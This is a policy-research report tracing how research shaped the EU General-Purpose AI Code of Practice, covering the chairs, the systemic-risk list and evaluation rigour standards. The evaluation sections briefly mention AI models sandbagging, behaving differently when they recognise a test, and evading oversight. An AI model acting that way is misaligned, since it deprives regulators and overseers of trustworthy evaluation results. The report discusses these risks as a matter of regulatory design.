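| 2, identifying and assessing risks | Matthias Samwald | Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl |
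| 3, technical measures | Yoshua Bengio | Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar |
| 4, risk management in the company | Marietje Schaake | Markus Anderljung, Anka Reuel |

Several of the drafters had published on the questions they now had to settle. Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, and Anderljung, of the think tank Centre for the Governance of AI, had co-written *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023). The paper argues that developers should test models for dangerous capabilities and use the results when deciding on training and release. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), with Anderljung as lead author, proposes safety standards for the most capable models. Reuel, at Stanford, led *BetterBench* (2024), a study of the quality of AI benchmarks. Her Stanford colleague Bommasani had worked on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on how much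 they disclose. Samwald, at the Medical University of Vienna, had studied how quickly AI systems reach top scores on benchmarks, after which the tests no longer show differences between them.

A chair could bring such work into a drafting discussion at any time, explain the method and answer objections. The chairs also knew the literature around their own papers, so a specialist in model testing could reasonably expect them to have read the main studies. Researchers in fields with no chair, such as the sociology of discrimination, depended more on the survey and its short text boxes.

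Three of the chairs were also working on the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the scientific evidence on the risks of general-purpose AI. Bengio chaired the report, Privitera was its lead writer, and Bommasani belonged to the writing group. The British government commissioned the report after the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. About 100 experts contributed, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD.

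The International AI Safety Report came out in an interim version in May 2024, before the AI Office invited anyone to take part in the Code. The full report followed on 29 January 2025, 14 days after written comments on the second draft closed and 41 days before the third draft. Other participants could not use the published report in a formal comment until March. Bengio, Privitera and Bommasani must have known much of its content while working on the first two drafts.

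The report was more useful to the drafters as a summary of evidence than as a source of wording, because it does not recommend policies. It also uses the term "systemic risks" differently from the Act, to describe broad effects on society such as job losses and the concentration of the AI market in a few companies. It discusses AI-assisted biological weapons and loss of human control under other headings, although these are the kind of large-scale harm the term refers to in the Act.

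The shared authorship makes it likely that the report's evidence reached the drafting discussions, but it does not show which measures the evidence changed. In the third draft, their first after the report came out, the chairs credit the literature only in general terms, which does not identify those measures either.

### Researchers as drafters

According to the European Commission's *Meet the Chairs leading the development of the first General-Purpose AI Code* (2024), the AI Office selected the chairs after an open call. Digital Watch reports that three members of the European Parliament raised concerns about the timing of the appointments and the international expertise of the group leaders before the names were public. More than half of the chairs worked at institutions outside the EU, including Stanford, Oxford, Cambridge, Montreal and Ottawa.

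Critics could also object to the choice of academics because few of them had experience writing rules, though Schaake had spent ten years in the European Parliament. Most came from computer science or AI governance, and the only lawyers were the two in charge of copyright. The chairs of the three groups that wrote the safety chapter, none of them lawyers, had to turn research into commitments that a regulator could check and that companies' lawyers would search for gaps.

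This lack of experience shows in the third draft. The copyright section is written in dense legal language, while the safety and security section contains drawings, a glossary, summaries of changes and material for future recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the start of a legal text). The AI Office had planned to appoint a chair to coordinate the four groups and keep their drafts consistent, but it never did.

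Still, the Act made researchers an obvious choice as chairs. Lawyers would have had to ask people like Samwald and Reuel about the state of the art in evaluation, and the AI Office could give researchers legal advice more easily than it could have taught lawyers about model testing. Under this arrangement, a research finding had to convince the chairs, and someone then had to put it into wording that fitted the Act.

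Peukert, who was involved in the process, has since said that the chairs adopted rules most participants rejected, and that the Commission did not always welcome the result. But he argues that the final text reflected the red lines of all the key actors, because otherwise the providers' signatures and the official approval could not have followed within three weeks. If he is right, good evidence could get a measure adopted over the objections of most participants, but probably not if the Commission or the main providers firmly refused it.

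Peukert, however, drafted the copyright rules and had no part in writing the safety chapter. A source at an AI governance non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry had resisted the measures on external evaluation and risk mitigation, but this was "nothing compared to" its resistance on copyright. The chairs of the safety chapter may therefore have had more freedom to follow the research than Peukert's account suggests.

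## Which risks the Code lists

The list of systemic risks determines how much a provider has to do under the safety and security chapter. A provider must analyse each risk it identifies, test the model for it, decide whether the level is acceptable and, if not, reduce it. The provider does not have to take these steps for a risk that is not on the list, unless it identifies that risk independently.

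The AI Act gave the chairs a definition of systemic risk and some examples. Article 3(65) defines it as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or the harm they could do. Recital 110 gives examples that international bodies have raised, including loss of human control, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, models that train other models, bias and discrimination, disinformation and harm to privacy.

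The six risks in the first draft closely follow this recital, and the AI Office was due to propose the first version of the list. The list therefore probably began as a summary of the law, so researchers were trying to change an existing list.

### From six required risks to four

| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
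|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Loss of control | Required | Required, as "loss of human oversight" | Required | Required |
| Automated AI research | Required | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Required | Required, as "large-scale, harmful manipulation" | Required, as "harmful manipulation" | Required, as "harmful manipulation" |
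| Large-scale discrimination | Required | Required | Conditional | Examine |
| Privacy | Optional | Consider | Conditional | Examine |
| Child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | Open question | Consider | Conditional | Examine |
| Major accidents and critical infrastructure | Optional | Consider | Conditional | Examine |
| Environment and democratic processes | Optional | Consider | Conditional | Examine |
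| Non-human welfare | Not listed | Consider | Conditional | Examine |
| Concentration of power and public mental health | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Examine |

"Required" means that every signatory must treat the risk as systemic. In the first draft, signatories could add an "optional" risk. In the second, they had to consider the additional risks, but the chairs did not specify what they had to do after that. "Conditional" means that signatories had to select a risk if they could reasonably foresee that the model would pose it and it was specific to high-impact capabilities. Under the final text, they must "examine" a risk, which means using it to compile a list of candidates and then deciding which are systemic.

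Discrimination was the only risk dropped from the required list. Automated AI research no longer has a separate entry, but signatories still have to assess it as part of loss of control.

In the first draft, published by the European Commission, the chairs asked participants which criteria make a risk systemic and which risks to add first. They also asked how the Code should deal with AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent.

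The chairs gave their criteria for listing risks in the European Commission's second draft. Some came from the definition in the Act. Others concerned how the harm unfolds, including whether it happens quickly, sets off further harm, is hard to reverse or can be caused by a few people. The chairs also added practical tests: major international frameworks should recognise the risk, providers should be able to assess it in the model, and existing work should show that at least part of it can be assessed. The last test favoured risks that companies already tested for, although the chairs also accepted work by scientists.

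In a note added to the second draft, the AI Office limited the chairs' authority over the list. It warned that the list might belong in the AI Office's own guidelines, because "systemic risk" has to mean the same thing for every provider, including those that do not sign the Code.

Of the required risks, manipulation changed most in content. In November the entry covered disinformation, loss of trust in the media and the "oversimplification of knowledge". By March it covered only manipulation likely to cause significant harm on a large scale. To help providers recognise it, the chairs referred them to the Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices, published in February 2025. The chairs rarely named a new document in their next draft, and this one was legal guidance, not research. They dropped the reference from the final version.

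### What changed after the first comments

Two organisations that published their comments on the first draft objected to the choice of risks. Hugging Face, which runs a large platform for sharing AI models, assessed all six in *EU AI Act* (2024), a post that draws on its submission. It considered cyber offence and discrimination the best supported by evidence, though hard to link to measurable features of a model. It called weapons risks remote and loss of control speculative, and argued that manipulation depends too much on context to test in the model alone. It wrote that automated AI research was at best a factor that could contribute to other risks.

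Hugging Face suspected that the chairs had followed the safety policies of the largest developers, because those companies would sign more readily if the Code covered risks they already worked on. It was more worried about unintentional harm from ordinary commercial use. One example was a global outage caused by faulty AI-written code, like the one that followed a failure at the security company CrowdStrike in July 2024. Another was a model that summarises people's records for decisions about unemployment benefits. Hugging Face also had an interest in the outcome, since many small developers use its platform and would find it hard to study remote risks on their own.

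CDT Europe, a civil society organisation in Brussels, made a similar argument from a human rights perspective in its *Code of Practice First Draft CDT submission* (2024). It wrote that the chairs had put speculative dangers ahead of documented ones. It cited research that found little evidence that models added much to the existing risk of biological or cyber attacks. On discrimination, it cited studies of prejudice against dialect speakers, race-based medical advice and bias in hiring.

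Several changes in the second draft match these comments:

- The chairs merged automated AI research into another risk and explained that capabilities are not risks in themselves, as Hugging Face had argued.
- They removed the word "dangerous" from the headings on model capabilities and propensities. Hugging Face had contrasted that word with the Act's term, "high-impact".
- They took "persuasion" out of the title of the manipulation entry. CDT Europe had pointed out that every political campaign tries to persuade people.
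- They added a note protecting legitimate research to the weapons entry, after CDT Europe had warned that work on a vaccine can resemble work on a weapon.

Other respondents could have made the same points, so the matches do not prove that these two organisations caused the changes. They show that the chairs could act on detailed criticism within three weeks.

CDT Europe's requests to expand the list had less success. It asked the chairs to delete "large-scale" from the discrimination entry because the term might exclude small minorities, and "illegal" because it would tie providers to unsettled law. The chairs kept both words and moved "illegal" into the title. CDT Europe also wanted abuse imagery, privacy and mass surveillance on the main list. The chairs put these among the additional risks, a small improvement because signatories now had to consider them.

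### A literature review with thirteen categories

Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, tried to find out which large-scale risks academics had written about. They started with 1,781 documents from three databases. Three researchers independently screened the titles and abstracts, settled disagreements by discussion, and kept 86 papers. The team used these papers to identify 13 categories of risk and 50 sources of risk (factors that contribute to it).

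Six of the 13 categories correspond to required risks in the first draft. They are control, discrimination, security, warfare (which includes nuclear, chemical and biological weapons), democracy and information. Fundamental rights, the economy and the environment were among the optional risks. The other four were missing from the first draft:

- Harm to non-humans, which covers animals and AI systems capable of suffering, has a counterpart in the second draft, where the chairs added "non-human welfare".
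- Irreversible change also has a partial counterpart there, since the chairs made irreversibility a criterion for choosing risks.
- Concentration of power did not appear as a risk until the final text.
- Governance, meaning the failure of regulators to keep up with AI, never became a risk in the Code. A provider could hardly test a model for it.

The review's title page is dated 22 November 2024, six days before comments on the first draft closed, but the review did not go online until December. The team could have sent the chairs a short summary in November. Other participants could easily have cited the review in the second feedback window.

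The chairs don't name the review where the drafts discuss the list. The second draft's examples of frameworks that recognise a risk are the G7's code of conduct for AI developers, the interim International AI Safety Report, a United Nations interim report and an OECD paper. All four came from governments, international bodies or experts they had commissioned.

Non-human welfare is the listed item most likely to have come from the review. It is unusual for a list of this kind, it was not in the November draft, and the team finished the paper between the two drafts. But the wording differs, and an animal protection group could have asked for the same addition, so the match is at most weak evidence that the review influenced the Code.

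Even with perfect timing, the review would have been of limited use for choosing the required risks. The chairs had asked for criteria and priorities, but Uuk and colleagues listed their categories alphabetically and did not judge how plausible any of the risks were. They had also only skimmed the 86 papers for this first version and were still coding them in detail.

They also concluded that systemic risks tend to build up gradually and rarely have a single source. But the chairs gave weight to harm that happens quickly or that a small group can cause. Those criteria fit a cyberattack much better than discrimination.

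### Why the chairs moved discrimination

The chairs gave their reasons in notes to the third draft, which Digital Watch reproduces. They had limited the list to risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They considered some of the omitted risks serious, but "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". They named the Act's rules on AI systems, the EU's data protection law and its two laws on online platforms and digital markets. They also did not want to fix a small set of risks and methods while so much was uncertain.

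Recruitment software shows both the strength and the weakness of this argument. The Act treats such software as high-risk, so its supplier already has duties, and the supplier can test for bias on realistic job applications. But if the bias comes from the underlying model, every product built on that model may inherit it, and a small software company can't retrain the model. The chairs had warned in December that a model could pass discriminatory patterns on to many applications, but in March they did not explain why this concern no longer justified a required entry.

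The chairs gave another reason in an online explainer. CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter from 16 organisations and individual experts, reports that the chairs wanted to make compliance "as easy as possible" and therefore built on the kind of safety framework that many companies already had. The signatories replied that only one of the company frameworks mentioned in the explainer seriously addressed human rights and child sexual abuse material. If the chairs started from existing company practice, they were unlikely to include discrimination on the list.

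Google and Microsoft had asked, in identically worded lobbying papers, for the Code to make discrimination an optional risk. They may have coordinated their requests or copied them from a common source, such as a trade association. The papers do not show whether the chairs saw the request or gave it any weight.

The chairs did not fully grant this request. Under the measure, signatories "shall" select any other systemic risk that they can reasonably foresee and that is specific to high-impact capabilities. In a note to the appendix, however, the chairs referred to "additional risks that providers may choose to assess and mitigate in the future". A lawyer would give more weight to the measure, but a provider that wanted to do less work could cite the note.

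Critics understandably read the risks as optional. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* supports that reading by citing a passage where the chairs use the word "optional", but the passage is about risk tiers, not the choice of risks. The article also reports that someone at a civil society workshop said requirements on AI companies needed to be reduced so that Europe would not miss out on innovation. Because of the workshop's confidentiality rule, readers cannot tell whether the speaker was one of the chairs.

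### Who objected, and when

CDT Europe argued for a strong discrimination entry in the first feedback window, four months before the chairs moved the entry. Hugging Face, another supporter, used the same window to recommend research into how biases add up when many services rely on the same model.

The March change drew opposition within days of the third draft's release on 11 March. Hugging Face responded on 13 March with *EU AI Act*, which noted that the company had already criticised the choice of risks in the first draft. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) followed on 18 March. It pointed out that the Act's definition mentions fundamental rights and Recital 110 mentions bias and privacy, yet none of these risks was on the required list. Both responses came before the 30 March deadline.

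The political objections came at the end of the window. On 25 March, MLex reported on a letter to Commissioner Virkkunen from people who had negotiated the Act for the Parliament and the Council. According to CDT, they argued that the chairs had read the definition too narrowly, since a model's reach or foreseeable effects can make a risk significant, and that the chairs did not need to add a further test of severity.

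The joint letter cites this one, so its signatories finished it on 25 March or later. They addressed it to Virkkunen, not the chairs, so it was an appeal to the Commission rather than a comment on the draft. The signatories included children's rights and free-expression groups and two AI governance think tanks, Pour Demain and The Future Society, so concern about discrimination extended beyond the groups that specialise in it.

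The joint letter is strongest on how the change would affect other parts of the Code. For example, outside testers would examine only the risks a provider had identified, so if a provider left out discrimination, the testers would not examine it either. The letter is less accurate about the change itself. Its signatories wrote that the chairs had downgraded abuse imagery to a voluntary measure, but no draft had ever listed it as a required risk.

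### Lateness, legal scope and pressure from providers

The chairs already had evidence and arguments about discrimination when they downgraded it in the third draft, so late input is a poor explanation for the change. CDT Europe had sent them references to studies from 2023 and 2024, and the review by Uuk and colleagues has a category for discrimination. In January 2025, between the second and third drafts, the full International AI Safety Report described new evidence of "more subtle forms of bias", as the joint letter points out. Three of the chairs had worked on that report.

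Timing did matter in another way. Discrimination was still a required risk in December, so those who wanted to keep it on the list had little reason to campaign in the second feedback window, while companies that wanted it removed had a strong reason to. These companies also met the chairs in January, after written comments had closed. The letters protesting the change came late because the chairs made the change late.

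The legal explanation fits the list better. Older and weaker models also show bias, so it is hard to call discrimination "specific" to the most advanced ones. Even in the second draft, the chairs attributed discrimination to a model's "propensities", or tendencies, rather than its capabilities. In a statement published with the final text, they still said the core of the definition was that a risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, and they mentioned "challenging legal constraints".

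But the Act did not force the chairs to move discrimination. The definition was the same when they included discrimination in the first two drafts, and Recital 110 mentions it. A recital can't override an article, but it can help interpret one, and this one supports a broader reading. The negotiators' letter does too, although their recollection of what they meant does not bind a court. The chairs may have examined the legal question more closely in the eight weeks before the third draft than in the three weeks before the second.

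Pressure from providers could explain the timing of the change. Google and Microsoft asked for it, and the chairs wanted a Code that companies could easily adopt. The joint letter's signatories feared that the chairs were "under huge pressure" to gain signatures. The four remaining risks also correspond to those OpenAI tracked in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy.

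The chairs kept manipulation in the final text even though OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion under its framework in April 2025, so company policy did not determine the whole list. All four risks also have a basis in Recital 110, so the match with OpenAI's list may only mean that both reflect the same international discussion.

The legal explanation is hard to separate from the pressure, because the companies made legal arguments. A chair who accepted that discrimination fell outside the definition may have been persuaded by the law, by a company's account of the law, or by the hope that the company would sign. Most likely, the legal definition determined which risk the chairs moved, and the wish for signatures made them more willing to read the definition narrowly. The case for pressure would be weaker if the Commission's records showed that respondents without ties to providers also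 asked for a narrower list in January.

### What the final text secured

Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act, said the Code's final text secured important provisions on fundamental rights. His side had demanded changes in March, so he had reason to present the result as a success, but the wording partly supports his claim.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025) requires a provider to identify the four specified risks and follow a set process to find others. The provider starts with five types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights, and lists the dangers its model might pose. It must draw on examples that include discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression and abuse imagery. The March draft required providers to consider such examples only "as appropriate". ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) also describes this step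 as mandatory for signatories.

The chairs also added fundamental rights elsewhere. The capabilities that can give rise to a systemic risk now include those that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights". Disregard for these rights is now an example of a model's misalignment with human values. The manipulation entry mentions harm to fundamental rights and the exploitation of people based on protected characteristics, such as ethnicity or disability.

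These provisions ensure that a provider considers discrimination, but not that it tests for it. After compiling its list, the provider checks each risk against three essential characteristics, one of which is that the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. Suppose a company finds that its new model rates job applicants with foreign names slightly lower, as its previous models did. It could conclude that the problem is not specific to advanced capabilities and take it no further under the Code. If the new model could handle entire benefit claims on its own, which earlier models could not, the company would find it much harder to dismiss the risk of discrimination in those decisions. It would then have to analyse that risk like any other on its list.

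Benifei is right that the final text is stronger on fundamental rights than the third draft, but it is weaker on discrimination than the first two. The improvement came after the March letters, so late political pressure may have achieved what early research had not. The chairs have not said what prompted the change.

How much the improvement matters depends on the AI Office. Providers must take into account relevant information it sends them, so it could send them evidence of discrimination. However, the chairs of the safety chapter suggested in their closing statement that the Commission could issue enforcement priorities "only applying to risks that are specific to the frontier of capabilities". If it did, most providers could stop at the first check.

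## How good an evaluation must be

A provider must test its model for each risk it has listed, but the AI Act does not explain when a test is good enough. It could ask its model a few easy questions about viruses, get poor answers and report that the model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon.

The chairs made their first attempt at a standard in Measure 10 of the European Commission's first draft. Four of its requirements shaped everything that followed:

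- Providers had to run "best-in-class" evaluations with suitable methods. The examples included benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a score), red-teaming and human uplift studies, which compare people who work with the model and people who work without it.
- They had to test with "high scientific rigour" and give testers enough time, access to the model and computing power.
- They had to use capability elicitation, meaning prompts, tools and fine-tuning, to bring out everything the model could do.
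- They had to test the model inside realistic products, and also in a set-up that revealed its greatest potential for harm.

The chairs did not define "best-in-class" or "rigour". Besides asking about rigour and when a provider could settle for less, they asked what makes a method suit a particular model and risk, and how to tell whether an evaluation was thorough enough. They also asked about providers that do not control the final product because they release their models openly or sell them only to other businesses. The table shows how the chairs' answers changed.

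| Subject | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of method | "Best-in-class" | "State-of-the-art", as most AI safety researchers would judge it | "State-of-the-art" | "At least state-of-the-art", beyond best practice |
| Rigour | Undefined | Internal validity, external validity, reproducibility, portability | Internal validity, external validity, reproducibility | The same three |
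| Elicitation | "Fully elicit" capabilities | Match what realistic misusers could do | Appropriate level, documented for each evaluation | Minimise under-elicitation; at least match relevant misusers and expected use |
| Numerical targets | None | 16 indicators for evidence collection | None | None |
| Time for testers | "Enough time" | "Enough time" | 20 business days, as an example | 20 business days, as appropriate for most cases |

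### A paper about a different kind of uncertainty

In August 2024, during the consultation, Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova of the University of Groningen published *The Dilemma of Uncertainty Estimation for General Purpose AI*, a paper on testing under the Act. It proposed that models should report how confident they are in each answer, and that this should become a mandatory part of training and evaluation.

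Their method needs several predictions for the same input. A developer can train several copies of a model (an ensemble, typically of five) or run one model 10 to 50 times while randomly switching off parts of it. With *M* predictions for an input *x*, the combined answer is their mean and the uncertainty is their variance:

μ(x) = (1/M) Σ modelᵢ(x)

σ²(x) = (1/M) Σ [modelᵢ(x) − μ(x)]²

A large variance means that the predictions disagree, so the answer is more likely to be wrong.

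The dilemma in the title is that these methods take more computing power, which could push a model over the Act's threshold for systemic risk. Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁴ operations, below the threshold of 10²⁵. Training five copies would take 1.5 × 10²⁵, and if the regulator counted them together, the company would face the stricter duties because it had added a safety feature.

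The chairs could have read the paper before they started drafting, but it had little relevance to Measure 10. The first draft required providers to report the uncertainty of their results, meaning the tester's uncertainty about a score, such as a model solving 40% of the tasks, give or take six points. Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova were writing about the model's confidence in its own answers, so the word "uncertainty" appearing in both texts is not evidence that the paper influenced the draft.

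### Four criteria from a working paper

*GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) was a much closer match. It named four qualities of a good evaluation and appeared on 21 November 2024, a week before comments on the first draft closed. Three of the four researchers worked at RAND, an American research organisation, and the fourth at Interface, a European think tank.

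- **Internal validity** means that a result is true within the test and does not come from flaws in the method. Rewording a benchmark question can change a model's score considerably. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, results varied from run to run even when the wording stayed the same.
- **External validity** means that a result is a good guide to behaviour outside the test. Meta tested whether its model Llama 3 would comply with harmful requests, but users can cheaply remove its safeguards by fine-tuning it. Its refusals in the test therefore reveal little about the risk after release.
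- **Reproducibility** means that the same data, methods, code and conditions give consistent results.
- **Portability** means that other organisations can easily run the same evaluation on their own equipment.

Four weeks later, the European Commission published the second draft, in which the chairs defined rigour by the same four qualities in the same order. The wording is also very close. In both texts, internally valid results "represent the truth in the evaluation setting", and portability lets others "consistently and seamlessly implement and assess" evaluations. Many examples match too, including random seeds, statistical power and a warning about leaking information about a model to another party.

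The first three qualities are common in science, and Paskov and colleagues cite earlier work in defining them, so a match on those alone would be weak evidence of influence. Portability is a less obvious choice, and the shared phrasing is very unlikely to be a coincidence. None of the four qualities was in the first draft. This is the best-supported case of research influence on the evaluation rules, although it rests on matching text. The chairs do not name the paper in the measure or in their explanation of the changes, where they write that most of the changes answered requests to clarify key terms.

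The definitions could have reached the chairs in several ways. The researchers wrote the paper partly for the chairs and the working groups, and each definition is short enough to submit in one of the survey's 500-character boxes. Two of the researchers, Everett Smith and Lisa Soder, had written a 2023 paper with vice-chair Markus Anderljung on outside scrutiny of language models. The chairs may have seen a manuscript before 21 November, or another participant may have passed on the definitions.

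Work on the paper began before the first draft of the Code came out, so it did not start as an answer to the chairs' open question. Its reference list includes web pages that the researchers consulted on 6 September, more than two months before the draft. Their work on the subject was finished when the drafters needed it, and it contained definitions that drafters could use almost unchanged.

The chairs did not adopt the paper's main proposal, a permanent taskforce of independent researchers within the bodies set up by the Act. The taskforce would have regularly updated the evaluation standards, approved outside evaluators and audited evaluations. Paskov and colleagues argued that fixed standards would soon be out of date, since methods change and test questions leak into training data. They also warned that their plan's extra procedures could drive away evaluators, who were already scarce,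 and that its standards could make people believe the risks were under control.

The signatories of a voluntary code cannot create an EU body, which probably explains why the taskforce proposal went no further. Signatories could have promised to cooperate with such a body, as the paper suggested. The nearest equivalent in the second draft was a provision that the AI Office could list methods that were not rigorous enough.

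The third draft, which Digital Watch reproduces, also dropped portability. Larger providers had to document the internal validity, external validity and reproducibility of each evaluation. In the second draft, portability was already the least important of the four qualities, with a target of 25% of evaluations for larger providers and 0% for small ones.

The final version of the chapter, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), keeps the other three. Its definition of reproducibility retains some of the idea of portability, listing public interfaces, technical standards and tools as possible evidence. The definition of internal validity has expanded since December to mention agreement between human graders, the model's written reasoning, and techniques that make it harder for a model to evade oversight. These techniques matter because a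 model that recognises a test may behave differently during it.

### Two workshops for evaluators

Specialists in model testing could also reach the drafters through a workshop that the AI Office held for them on 13 December 2024. Submissions were due on 8 December, ten days after the survey on the first draft closed. More than 70 organisations were involved, but the AI Office limited who was eligible.

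The workshop took place six days before the second draft came out. That was enough time to correct a definition or add an example, but hardly enough to rethink a measure. Larger changes would have had to wait for the third draft.

A second workshop followed on 28 April 2025, about four weeks after the last survey had closed and ten weeks before the final text. Most participants no longer had a formal way to comment by then, but eligible evaluators could still have suggested better wording for the rules on rigour or elicitation. This gave them an advantage over, for example, a civil society group that worked on discrimination. No published record links a particular change to either workshop.

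### Who decides what is state of the art

In the second draft, the chairs replaced "best-in-class" with "state-of-the-art", the term in the Act. They defined a state-of-the-art method as one that most AI safety researchers would accept as among the best indicators of what a model can do, tends to do or causes. They also ruled out benchmarks on which models already reach top scores, a problem called saturation that Samwald had studied.

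This definition gave researchers considerable authority, but it was hard to apply. Nobody polls AI safety researchers on individual tests, so a provider and the AI Office could each have claimed to know the majority view. Many of these researchers also work for the companies that the Code covers.

In the final text, Samwald and colleagues define the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice". Best practice is what the providers of the most capable models accept as the best way to assess and reduce risks. A company therefore cannot meet the standard just by doing what its competitors do. But the new definition does not specify who identifies the forefront, and it no longer explicitly excludes saturated benchmarks.

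The chairs also answered their question about when a provider may do less. In December they allowed less rigorous work for preliminary and exploratory research, as long as the provider documented it. The final text exempts the lighter tests that a provider runs at chosen points throughout a model's life from the detailed quality rules. Those rules apply in full to the complete risk assessment, which the provider must carry out at least before it places the model on the market. Even in that assessment, a less advanced method may be enough if it can conclusively rule out the risk.

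### Percentages that companies could have gamed

The second draft contained 16 key performance indicators for evidence collection. For the highest risk tier, 80% of the evaluations in a provider's report had to be state of the art, and half of them had to have been reproduced. Across all tiers, 75% had to have high internal and external validity, and every evaluation had to include a statement of uncertainty.

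A provider could have met some of these targets without testing its model any better. For example, if only three of its six evaluations were valid, it could add six routine tests that use well-established methods and raise the valid share to nine out of twelve, or 75%. The three invalid evaluations, perhaps the only ones on biological weapons, would stay as they were.

The chairs explain in their notes to the third draft that they removed several of the indicators because these were "vulnerable to specification gaming", meaning that a company could satisfy the wording but miss the purpose. They instead required larger providers to explain why each evaluation was state-of-the-art, how valid it was and how well it covered the expected use of the model.

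The final text gives the AI Office more material to check. A provider must report all relevant results and describe how it ran and scored each evaluation. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. A reader of the samples might notice that a model scored poorly because it refused to answer or because a software fault stopped it halfway, rather than because it lacked the ability.

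External validity is a better test of an evaluation's quality than a percentage, but it is harder for the regulator to assess. Any official could have checked whether a company had reached 75%. To judge external validity, the AI Office needs staff who could have designed the evaluation themselves.

### Getting a model to show what it can do

The result of an evaluation depends heavily on how hard the testers try. A model might fail to find a flaw in a program when it has one attempt and a simple prompt, but succeed with programming tools and fifty attempts. A company would have a financial reason to stop after the first attempt, and it would then underestimate the danger.

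The first draft required providers to "fully elicit" a model's capabilities. Nobody can show that they have done so, since another prompt or tool may always bring out more. In the second draft, the chairs instead required providers to match the "realistic elicitation capabilities of potential misuse actors", meaning people who might use the model to cause harm. The chairs also asked for methods that reduce the risk of sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs worse in a test than it could.

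For the most severe risks, a provider also had to put roughly as much effort into elicitation as into its leading research projects outside safety. The indicator for this requirement was a target of 75% of the engineering hours spent on the largest such project. For lower risk tiers, the target was 33%.

Paskov and colleagues also called for strong elicitation through fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps). The first draft had named those techniques a week earlier, so the chairs did not need the paper for this point.

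The final text drops the hour targets along with the other indicators and instead describes the required result. Samwald and colleagues require techniques that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model. Providers must be at least as good at eliciting the model's capabilities as the misusers in their own risk scenarios, and must test the model with the kinds of tools it is likely to have in use.

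The provider writes the scenarios, and a scenario about a lone amateur requires much less elicitation than one about a well-funded criminal group. The AI Office therefore has to examine the scenario before it can judge the test.

The rule is specific enough for outsiders to apply. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) sets out what eight companies, five American and three Chinese, have disclosed about their elicitation and compares it with the final text. One entry records flexible limits on how much text a model could generate in cyber tests, and results over five attempts in tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Such a comparison can only cover what companies choose to report, so it might rank a company with thorough but unpublished tests below one that tests less and publishes more.

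From the third draft on, the chairs also required evaluation teams to combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. Members could show this with a relevant doctorate, a widely used evaluation method they had developed, or three years of work in the field. In the third draft, 20 business days "could, e.g., indicate" that a team had enough time. In the final text, at least 20 days "is appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". The chairs cite no study for this number in either version.

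### Testing the model as people will use it

A model that is harmless when it only answers questions may cause harm once it has internet access and can run code. The first draft therefore required tests in realistic AI systems, but a provider that sells its model to other businesses may not know what they will build with it.

The chairs' first solution, in the second draft, applied to providers that did not build products themselves. These providers had to enforce licence terms requiring their customers to test the model in their own systems, to the same standard of rigour. This might have worked for a few large customers, but it would have been close to impossible for a model that anyone can download. A small software company could also hardly have met the standards of a leading AI developer.

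In March the chairs dropped the requirement that providers collect information through licences, and let them choose other ways to learn about risks. In the final text, the provider does the testing and must take account of the systems it plans or is considering. It must also take account of systems in which customers already use similar models, if it knows of them and cannot rule out that its own model will be used in the same way.

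The rules on testing in different languages also changed. The first draft suggested that tests of multilingual models take "European diversity" into account, and the third called for best efforts to cover all major European languages where the risk warranted it. The evaluation rules in the final text no longer mention languages. They require tests in the "modalities" relevant to the risk, such as text, images or audio, and in the expected context of use, so a provider could still conclude that it has to test for manipulation in Polish or Greek.

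### What existing benchmarks measure

Benchmarks are the cheapest form of evaluation, so it matters whether the existing ones cover the risks in the Code. Before the chairs finished the Code, Reuel's *BetterBench* had assessed the quality of benchmarks against 46 criteria and found that even well-known ones often lacked clear documentation. In August 2025, a month after the final text, *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examined their coverage.

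The team, based mainly at Sapienza University of Rome, reviewed which benchmarks OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google used in their public reports. They chose five of these and added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam, totalling 194,955 questions. They then sorted the questions by the capabilities and propensities that the Code lists as sources of risk.

There were too many questions to label by hand, so the researchers used a language model as the judge. Experts first labelled a sample of 597 questions, and the researchers compared three models' labels with theirs. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the experts most closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then used it to label every question.

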